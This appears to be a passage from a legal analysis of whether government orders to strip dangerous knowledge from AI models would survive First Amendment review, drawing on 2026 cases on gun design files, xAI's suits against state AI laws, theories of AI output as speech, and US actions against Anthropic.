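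Gorsuch explained that a law regulates speech only incidentally in two situations. It may restrict speech because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or it may restrict an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as a ban on outdoor fires might stop someone from burning a flag. The first situation requires a close causal connection between the speech and a separate crime. Chiles's advice had no such connection because her clients could lawfully pursue the changes they wanted. The government would argue that a model's answers about pathogens come closer to the first situation because building a biological weapon is a crime. The connection would still be weak for most users, who ask about viruses for lawful reasons.

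Colorado also asked the Court to recognize an exception for substandard medical care, citing traditions of licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits. Gorsuch replied that a state cannot combine separate traditions into a new and broader exception. He added that the first state licensing bill for counsellors dated only from 1976. A government defending a removal order might cite nuclear secrecy, which is older, but would have difficulty combining atomic secrets, export controls and bomb-making laws into a general exception for dangerous knowledge.

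The ruling leaves the government one promising argument. Colorado's law allowed counsellors to support a client's identity but not to help change it, so the Court treated it as viewpoint discrimination, the most suspect kind of speech rule. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise a "different and more difficult question". A ban on methods for making a virus more contagious favours no viewpoint, so a government would cite Kagan's opinion to ask for a milder test. However, she was discussing medical care, and only two justices signed the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect challenges to other laws on medical practice. Whether it helps AI developers also depends on whether a model's answers are anyone's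 speech.

### Guilty minds and lawful information

These laws punish people for what they intend or for whom they knowingly help, and leave the information itself lawful. That is an odd way to prevent harm. As Kendrick (2016) observes, First Amendment protection often depends on the speaker's state of mind, even though an incendiary statement does the same damage whatever the speaker intended. The usual justification is that an intent requirement protects innocent speakers, such as a chemistry teacher who knows that one pupil in a million might misuse a lesson.

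Volokh (2019) questions whether purpose should matter at all. He notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes treated motive as irrelevant to constitutional protection, including when Chief Justice Roberts called it "entirely irrelevant" in a 2007 campaign-finance case. If Roberts's statement applied generally, it would undermine both *Rice* and the part of section 842(p) that covers publishing to strangers. It would not help a government seeking a removal order, because the information would then be protected regardless of who published it or why.

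None of the three example orders depends on anyone's intent or on who uses the model, so the exceptions for incitement and for speech integral to crime would not cover them. A developer could also argue that the orders restrict more speech than necessary, since section 842(p) already lets the government punish people who deliberately spread weapons instructions, without restricting anyone else. Congress could strengthen that law before trying to remove knowledge from every user's model.

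But laws that depend on intent have a gap that matters more with AI. An attacker who needs an expert must usually find a person willing to help, and that person can go to prison or report the plan. A model can give similar help without anyone else knowing what the user intends. Section 842(p) would not cover the user, who only received instructions, or a developer who knew nothing about the request. The first AI liability suits have begun to test whose state of mind counts when a model writes the answer. The government could argue that the gap justifies acting on the model itself. It could point to some states' restrictions on files for printing guns, which apply whatever the distributor's purpose, and to Britain, which punishes people for possessing certain information useful to terrorists. It would still have to show why a less sweeping measure, such as requiring developers to monitor suspicious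 requests, would not close the gap.

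## Files for printing guns

The federal bomb-making law does not cover ordinary firearms, so officials had to find other ways to stop a Texas company that posted designs for a printable pistol online in 2013. The State Department tried export controls, and New Jersey later tried a criminal law. The resulting lawsuits led to a 2026 ruling that the First Amendment does not cover some computer code.

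### The Liberator and the export rules

Cody Wilson co-founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make gun regulation technologically irrelevant, according to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* In May 2013 the company released files for the Liberator, the first working handgun that a person could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. Days later the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down. It classed them as "technical data" under the arms export rules, which had earlier covered encryption software, and treated posting them where foreigners could download them as an export that needed approval. By then people had downloaded the company's designs hundreds of thousands of times, and other websites still offered them three years later, The Washington Times (2016) reported.

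Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let it post the files while the case continued. According to *The Right to Share Arms?*, an applicant must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable injury, that this injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order would not harm the public interest. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

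Judge Davis (2016), who wrote for the majority, relied only on the last two requirements. He reasoned that if the court wrongly allowed publication, nobody could recall the files from the internet, whereas if it wrongly refused, the company could publish later. Judge Warren had used the same reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article, but he also considered whether the government was likely to win. The Fifth Circuit expressly left open whether the files were speech and whether the licence rule was a prior restraint. Its argument about recall was also weak because the files had already spread.

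Judge Edith Jones dissented, accusing the majority of letting the government suppress lawful, unclassified and publicly available information merely by invoking national security. She also objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without meaningful court review, the same defect Judge Fletcher had found in the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. Weinberg, in *an early look at how courts think about exporting*, notes that Jones examined the claim of danger instead of accepting it, and found the claim badly lacking.

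The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company sell its design files to American customers. Von Sohsten reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, the Justice Department advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds. The Justice Department's advice fits what its lawyers said about cryptographic research in 1978.

### New Jersey's criminal law

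As soon as the federal government withdrew, in July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under state nuisance and negligence law unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and other code or instructions stored as a digital model that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part.

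Prosecutors need not prove that the distributor wanted anyone to commit a crime, or that anyone printed a gun. The legislature defined "distribute" to include publishing, displaying and sharing, whether or not for profit. But the law applies only to digital models, so a printed engineering drawing of the same pistol would apparently be legal. This distinction is like the one between the book and the disk in *Karn*. Since 2020 Defense Distributed has again offered its files online, but it screens out New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence.

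California, Delaware and Washington have also passed laws on printable guns, according to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Everytown, a gun-control group, supported New Jersey in court. A New York bill would also punish people who possess files for printing guns and intend to use them to make guns illegally.

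Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged New Jersey's actions in federal court. The two sides spent years arguing over which court should hear the case. A Texas judge transferred the claims to New Jersey in 2021, and the Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the transfer was wrong. The New Jersey court declined to send the case back and later dismissed it.

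### The Third Circuit's test for code

The Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal on February 12, 2026. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) distinguished coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies at all, from protection, meaning whether a particular restriction on covered speech is lawful. Lawyers often treat these as one question. For example, the First Amendment covers a restaurant sign, but a town may still limit the sign's size.

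The plaintiffs had argued that all computer code is protected speech. Krause agreed with earlier appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but found that they had reached that result in different ways. In *Bernstein* the majority relied on evidence that cryptographers actually used source code to explain and test ideas. In *Junger* the Sixth Circuit found it enough that people could use it that way. In *Corley* the Second Circuit asked who receives the message, and treated a programmer's commands to a computer as never protected.

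Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of source code to a musical score. Playing music is always expressive, she wrote, and writing down a score does not by itself make a machine do anything. She repeated Orin Kerr's point about the bank robber, and added that a ban on distributing ransomware does not automatically violate the First Amendment. She concluded that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone seeking protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

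The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court had described creating and sharing information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Krause answered that this remark was not part of the holding. She thought the files were more like aeronautical charts. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher was not liable for errors in a book about mushrooms, but it distinguished books from charts, which it compared to a compass and treated as products.

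This comparison is looser than Krause's opinion implies, because *Winter* was about liability for mistakes, not about whether a government may ban accurate information. It also helps a developer more than it helps the government, because a scientific paper on a pathogen is much more like the mushroom book than the chart. The ruling therefore gives little support to Order A, the rule on training data.

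To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, Krause directed courts to consider five things:

- **Technical nature:** for example, whether the code is source code or object code.
- **Use in context:** how the writer or user actually interacts with it.
- **Speaker and recipient:** whether a programmer is addressing another person or a machine.
- **Purpose:** whether the code performs a function, expresses an idea, or does both.
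- **Message:** what the code communicates, if anything.

She did not explain how to weigh the factors against each other. Most code both performs a task and conveys information to a skilled reader, and she said little about how much expression is enough. The phrase "purely functional" suggests that even a modest expressive use would suffice, but a judge could also treat that use as incidental and find the regulated use functional. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) read the decision as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code.

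### What the company failed to plead

Krause did not apply the five factors to the gun files because she found that the complaint contained too few facts. At this stage, a court accepts the facts in a complaint as true but disregards bare conclusions.

First, the plaintiffs had not identified which files New Jersey had banned. Their term "digital firearms information" covered everything from printable models to plain text files about federal gun laws, which the state had not restricted. They listed technical file types without explaining which were for design and which were for manufacturing. They described some files only as "concerning" the Liberator, a description that could also fit a history of the pistol.

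Second, the plaintiffs had not shown that the restricted files were expressive. They said that each file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". Krause dismissed this as a conclusion. She wanted to know what information the files provided, how people used them, whether they were part of the printing process and what ideas they conveyed.

A better complaint might follow the cryptographers' sworn statements in *Bernstein*. A gun designer could describe engineers who open a digital model to study how a part works, change its dimensions and publish comments on it. The trial judge told Defense Distributed what its complaint lacked and offered it a chance to add facts, but the company chose to appeal without changing the complaint. Wilson told Courthouse News that the company had described what it did, and he called the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question".

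His complaint has some merit. The plaintiffs alleged that the files "do not self-execute" and that design files are not ready to go into a printer. These allegations concern technical nature and use, two of the five factors. Krause quoted them but never explained why they counted for so little.

### What the court left undecided

Everytown Law's headline that the court found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating these files overstates the ruling. Krause decided that these plaintiffs had not shown that the First Amendment applied. She did not decide whether it covers gun design files, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if it does. The trial judge had put off three other issues for the same reason, and the appeal left them unresolved.

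The first issue was whether the law is content neutral. New Jersey can argue, as the film studios did in *Corley*, that its law applies based on what a file can make a printer do, not on any idea it expresses. The company can answer that the law bans models of guns but allows models of chairs, so an official has to look at what the file depicts.

The second issue was prior restraint. The 2018 law punishes distribution after it happens, and courts usually treat such laws more leniently than licensing requirements. The attorney general's letter is easier to challenge because he threatened to sue unless publication stopped, and under *Bantam Books* a court can treat official threats as censorship.

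The third was overbreadth, the rule that a court may strike down an entire law if it prohibits too much protected speech compared with its lawful uses. New Jersey's law doesn't require a criminal purpose, so an engineering teacher who emailed a model of a gun part to an unlicensed student could be committing a crime.

Krause rejected the claim that the law was too vague. The plaintiffs had objected to the words "may be used", because a file that helps one programmer might be useless to another. She replied that the law covers a narrow class of files with one stated function, and that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact for a jury. Some cases may need careful proof, but that does not make the law vague. A removal order would be hard to draft this way, because New Jersey could name a type of file and a type of machine, whereas what counts as "specific and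 practical help" in making a biological weapon depends heavily on who is reading.

### Should design files count as speech without more?

The critics' main objection is that Krause considered the code's function too early. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the First Amendment should cover code that communicates with people, whatever else it does. A judge would consider its function afterwards, when asking whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it. They point out that incitement and threats also have practical effects, yet courts still treat them as speech and ask when the government may punish them.

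Blackman and Flores compare the gun files to blueprints. A person can open a design file to study or alter the model, but making a gun from it takes additional software, equipment, materials and human judgment. The Cato Institute's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State* argued similarly in the earlier litigation that the company distributed computer code, not arms. Blackman and Flores also object to the burden of proof. If plaintiffs must explain an unfamiliar technology in expert detail before a court will apply the First Amendment, many will lose before they can gather evidence.

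Everytown Law replies that the files are designed "predominantly if not solely" to let people make guns, and that anyone claiming First Amendment protection should have to show that the files do more than that. On this view, a file's readability proves little, because nearly every digital object conveys something to an expert. If readability were enough, a state would have to defend ordinary software safety rules as restrictions on speech.

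The reply is more persuasive for files that are ready for the printer than for design files. A person can print a finished manufacturing file without looking at its contents, but has to understand a design to edit it. That difference supports Krause's insistence on knowing which files were at issue, but not demanding much more once a plaintiff has shown that people read and modify the files. The critics' approach is then better, because it requires the government to produce evidence of danger instead of ending the case before anyone has examined that evidence.

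### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April, and the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10, 2026 (No. 26-184). Their first question is whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas. The second is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts, so Blackman and Flores emphasize that Krause expressly rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Junger*. They add that the Second and D.C. Circuits have also treated code as speech.

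The disagreement with *Junger* is narrower than the plaintiffs claim. *Junger* was about source code, and Krause noted that gun design files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code. In the D.C. Circuit case, *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), the government had conceded that the First Amendment applied. The second question also assumes that the files are communicative, but Krause found that the plaintiffs had failed to show this. A justice who wanted to settle the law on code might prefer a case with a fuller description of the files.

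A Florida case could supply one. On February 27, a federal judge there adopted the five-factor test and denied temporary relief to publishers of gun files because their complaint also lacked the necessary facts. Unlike Defense Distributed, the publishers amended their complaint. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general as defendants.

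New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), but the Supreme Court asked for a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket. The Court rarely takes a case without first asking for a response, so the request suggests that at least one justice was interested. By December 2 the Court had not ruled on the petition. If it declines the case, the five-factor test will remain binding on federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, including those in Delaware, which has its own law on printable guns.

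## Are a model's weights and answers speech?

Judge Krause would not apply the First Amendment to the gun files until someone explained what ideas they conveyed. A developer fighting a removal order would have to give a similar explanation for a language model. The developer could claim protection for its choice of training data, the weights or the model's answers, and could also rely on its users' right to receive those answers. Order A, the rule on training data, interferes with the developer's choice of documents. Orders B and C concern a finished model, and officials would enforce them by examining the answers it can produce.

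### Choosing the training data

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court came close to saying that data is speech. Data companies bought pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed and turned them into reports, which drug makers' sales staff used to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but still let researchers and others use them. The Court struck the law down 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", and he distrusted a rule that withheld information from some users but not others.

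Order A makes a similar distinction, since a small company may train on the listed documents and a large developer may not. But Kennedy saw only a "strong argument" that the records themselves were speech and did not decide the point, because Vermont's law was aimed at what salespeople could tell doctors. Training a model doesn't communicate anything to anyone, so the developer would have to argue that training data is a raw material of speech. It could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. That case helps only if the model's answers are speech too.

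Another argument is that a developer acts as an editor. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. She added that a state may not override those choices to balance the views presented. Five justices supported this part of the opinion. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, called it non-binding because the Court only sent the cases back for the lower courts to examine the laws more fully.

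Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about software that makes the choices itself. She thought an algorithm carries out a human decision when a company tells it to delete posts supporting a particular candidate. But if the company asks an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines what is hateful, she was unsure whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" had made an expressive choice.

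Her doubt applies to some choices about training data more than others. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic decided to leave out weapons material, and one could defend that decision as editorial judgment. But developers also gather text in bulk, and their staff have not read most of it. An order to drop some of those documents would override very few editorial decisions. A developer therefore has a stronger editorial argument against a ban on filtering than against an order to filter, unless it can show that it deliberately kept the material in.

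A law barring developers from training on any article that criticised the government would fail under almost any reading of *Moody*, since its only purpose would be to change the balance of opinion. Order A has a different purpose, so a court would have to decide whether editorial freedom covers facts as well as opinions. Newspapers also choose which facts to print, and the *Progressive* case was entirely about facts.

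### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, made the editorial argument when it sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. The state's AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" when people used their systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI described how people choose which sources to train a model on, which sample answers to reward, what standing instructions to give it and which answers to block. It gave the hypothetical example of a developer in Oklahoma City who trains a model to name the local star, and not a rival from Denver, as the best basketball player.

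The argument works well for instructions that somebody wrote. Grok's published prompts include an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated, and a law forcing xAI to delete that line would clearly interfere with a message. But the argument works poorly for much of a model's output. xAI cited a test as evidence that rivals build their values into their models. A blogger had asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car, and only Grok's answer accounted for the need to bring the car. xAI blamed the other answers on "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the other three models got a trick question wrong, and that nobody at those companies chose the answer.

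xAI also objected that the law exempted uses meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and so took sides. A removal order aimed at pathogens would avoid that objection. It would not avoid a second one, that officials could enforce the law only by examining what Grok said on particular subjects, which is the usual sign of a content-based rule. Order B depends on that kind of examination.

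The Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. HR Dive reported that xAI would return to court within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law. The legislature then passed a narrower replacement (Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026)), and by July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) described the old law as repealed. The court had not ruled on whether training a model is editing when it suspended enforcement, and the repeal makes such a ruling unlikely in this case.

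### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which is in force, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it. A developer that filtered out weapons material would presumably have to disclose that as cleaning or processing.

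xAI challenged the law as compelled speech, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it on March 4, 2026. The choice of test mattered as much as the result. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a law making a company speak normally faces strict scrutiny, with two exceptions for commercial speech:

- Under *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
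- Under *Zauderer*, a case about lawyers' advertisements, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that reach this test survive it.

Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He was tempted to apply *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court had used it only against misleading advertising, and applied *Central Hudson* instead. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

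The ruling gives limited support to a removal order. xAI had argued that California was trying to change Grok's views indirectly, by targeting the data. Bernal answered that the law showed no plan "to regulate or censor models based on the datasets" used to train them. Order A would openly regulate models that way, so its defenders could not rely on his reasons for choosing the milder test. They could still use his ruling to defend one clause of the order, which requires the developer to certify that it has searched its data and deleted what it found. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of contested questions. A certificate about a completed search fits that advice better than one declaring the finished model safe.

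The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI says rivals would learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting California in July. It argued that courts should review laws less strictly when they spread accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, Knight Institute, 2026). The case is about whether the state may make xAI describe its data, so the judges can decide it without ruling on whether the state could make xAI change that data.

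### The weights

One argument against protecting weights as speech is that they aren't written for people to read. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that programmers write source code partly for each other, while weights serve as instructions for a machine. Even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from looking at a model's weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein was responding to civil society groups and academics who had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment.

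He considered the reply that weights are a kind of scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph, or that they are a compressed version of the training text. But he wrote that people mainly use weights to make a computer produce answers. He admitted that speech and non-speech lie on a spectrum, and put weights comfortably at the non-speech end.

The fact that people can't read weights doesn't by itself settle whether they are speech, because a film on a DVD is speech even though nobody can read it off the disc's surface. The better distinction is that a DVD holds one finished work, while weights can generate an unlimited number of answers that nobody has composed. Some people do study weights, and *Deep Ignorance* is an example of such research. Under Krause's five factors, researchers doing this work would have a much better claim than a company selling a chatbot, and they could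 offer the same kind of evidence as the cryptographers in *Bernstein*.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is for symbolic acts, such as posting weights to protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win under the draft-card test from *O'Brien*. The second, which matters far more, is that restricting weights may violate users' rights if it keeps them from using the model. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not protected.

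This exception is wide enough to cover the example of a ban on criticism. If a state forbade anyone to publish the weights of a model that criticises the government, the law would depend on what the model told its users, even if the state called weights machine parts. The same is true of Order C. Officials would want the weights changed because of what people could learn from the model, so the developer would mainly defend the model's answers rather than its weights. Rozenshtein's position is most useful to a government that wants to restrict downloads of a model while leaving it available online. As he points out, most people use AI through a company's servers and never need the weights. No court has yet decided whether the First Amendment covers weights.

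### Whose speech is an answer?

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that effective laws against the dangers that removal orders address, including bioterrorism, will have to limit what models can say. Salib thinks the Constitution allows such limits. On his account, a model has no constitutional rights, so its answers are not its own protected speech. They are not the developer's speech, because the developer built a system able to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company believes or has thought of. He compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's expression. The answers are not the user's speech either, just as a librarian's reply is not the speech of the person who asked the question.

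Salib argues that the First Amendment still limits how government can regulate AI answers. Listening and making loudspeakers are not speech, but the First Amendment gives them some protection because they help people speak and hear. He would treat AI answers the same way, and review laws on them less strictly than laws on human speech.

Austin and Levy (2025) propose a simpler rule in *Speech Certainty*, a *Stanford Law Review* article. They argue that something counts as speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. A model's output is therefore not its programmer's speech, they say, because someone who trains a model, unlike someone who writes an ordinary program, can never be certain what it will produce. xAI's own account of its work partly supports them, since its lawyers told the Colorado court that a newly trained model may show "unintended behaviors, such as fabricating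 facts".

The rule is clear, but it seems to exclude some human art. In 1951 John Cage composed a piece for twelve radios, and neither he nor the performers could know what the audience would hear. A court would surely protect it. Austin and Levy could answer that Cage's expression lay in the idea of the piece, but a developer could say the same about its design for a chatbot. The Supreme Court has also protected people who pass on words they did not choose. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), it ruled for parade organisers who had been lax about whom they admitted and had no single message.

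The opposing view is that answers are protected because of the people who develop and use the models. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) gives three reasons: developers shape a model's answers, users have a right to receive information even from a source with no rights of its own, and users also speak through models, for instance when they ask for a draft of a letter to a newspaper. Two advocacy groups, TechFreedom and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), also hold that the rights of developers or listeners cover AI output.

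We can compare these theories by applying each to a law that forbids models from criticising the government, and then to an order to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious.

| View | Ban on criticising the government | Order to remove pathogen methods |
|---|---|---|
| Salib | Fails even the milder test, because suppressing an opinion is not a legitimate purpose | Likely to survive if the danger is real and the order is reasonably narrow |
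| Austin and Levy | The developer has no speech claim over the answers, so users would have to object | The same, so the order stands unless users can defeat it |
| Volokh, Lemley and Henderson | Fails as viewpoint discrimination | Faces strict scrutiny, and survives only if no less restrictive measure would work |

The ban on criticism is a serious problem for any theory that protects only the developer's speech. A government that could stop every model from discussing its failings would control a source that more than a billion people use, and it would be odd if the Constitution allowed this because the programmers had not predicted the models' wording. Austin and Levy's test therefore needs to be combined with a strong right for users. Once a court recognises that right, the government also loses much of its advantage on pathogens.

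Salib handles both examples sensibly, but courts may not accept his milder test. The Supreme Court refused to apply a lenient test in *Holder* because the ban on advising terrorist groups depended on content, and an order to remove virology knowledge would too. The approach of Volokh and his co-authors fits existing doctrine better, but it would require the government to justify a pathogen order under the strictest test available. That burden is heavy but fair, and a government with good evidence of danger and a narrow order might meet it.

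### The user's right to the answers

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the American recipients' right to receive information, not on any right of the foreign publishers. A developer would argue that a chatbot's user is in the same position as Lamont, whom the post office had notified that it was holding his copy of the *Peking Review*.

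The right has been weaker when the government was using another recognised power. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom officials had refused to admit to the country. The Court agreed that this affected the professors' right to hear him, but upheld the refusal because the officials had given a legitimate reason. If the government based Order C on its national security powers, it would want a judge to follow *Mandel*. The analogy is poor because Mandel was a foreigner seeking entry, while an American company's model is already in the country.

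The users' right came up in a suit for damages, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies runs an app on which people talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive the chatbots' words.

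Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, so the lack of a human speaker did not by itself decide the question. But she said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had compared the app with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive, and she cited Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. She let most of the claims go forward, including claims that the app was a defective product.

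FIRE asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that the ruling neglected the rights of both the company and its users. No higher court took up the question, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Conway, a trial judge, declined to decide the question at an early stage, so lawyers overstate her ruling when they cite it as a holding that chatbot output is not speech.

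Part of Conway's reasoning weakens the case for removal orders. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia complained of defects in the app itself, such as its design, and not where Garcia complained of ideas or expressions within it. Information about a virus belongs to the second category, so her reasoning would not support a government that called dangerous knowledge a product defect.

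### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Another xAI suit concerns a state law that comes closer to a removal order, because it makes developers responsible for what their systems can produce. Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, according to Kosseff's *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026). Victims can also sue.

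xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and called it an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. The Justice Department again filed on the company's side (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A developer that later received a removal order from the federal government could remind the court of that support.

The trial judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it passed to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended enforcement while xAI appeals. Courts usually grant such relief only to a party with some prospect of success, but the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments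 the judges found promising.

Kosseff says the law imposes strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable without intending or knowing about the violation. He thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before a state can hold AI companies liable. *Smith v. California* (1959) shows why that matters. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, without proof that he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed because a seller who is liable for obscene books he knows nothing about will stock only books he has inspected, and the public will lose lawful books along with the obscene ones.

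The same thing could happen to a model. A company that faces $500,000 for every filter failure may decide that the only safe course is to make the system unable to produce the images, and it might give up lawful images of the human body as well. That would be removal in effect, although the law does not require it. Order B goes further by ruling out refusal safeguards from the start, so a challenger could more easily prove the loss of lawful answers.

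In reply, Minnesota can cite *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which its supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, because the harm to victims was grave and the statute was narrow. That law punished people who deliberately shared real images. The state would now have to show that a rule covering toolmakers regardless of intent is just as narrow. A government defending a removal order would have the same task. It could point to a larger harm, but the link between the tool and the harm would be weaker, because a nudified picture injures its subject as soon as it circulates, while instructions for a pathogen injure nobody until someone follows them.

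None of the xAI suits asks whether a state may require that a model lack certain knowledge. No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech, or whether choosing training data is an editorial act. Developers may also be unwilling to argue these points against a removal order, because few companies would want to be seen defending their model's knowledge of nerve agents. A vaccine laboratory that had relied on the model might be a better challenger. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), however, the Supreme Court said that listeners may sue over lost speech only if they have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A laboratory with a contract for the model could show a connection, but it would still have to persuade the court that the model's answers come from a speaker.

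## The 2026 US government actions against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department in effect shut off two of Anthropic's models worldwide, and a customer that had lost access went to court. Earlier that year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use of Claude. In both disputes officials used federal power to influence what Anthropic's models would do, but they did not order the company to remove any knowledge from them.

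### The Fable and Mythos letter

Late on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, to any foreign person. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

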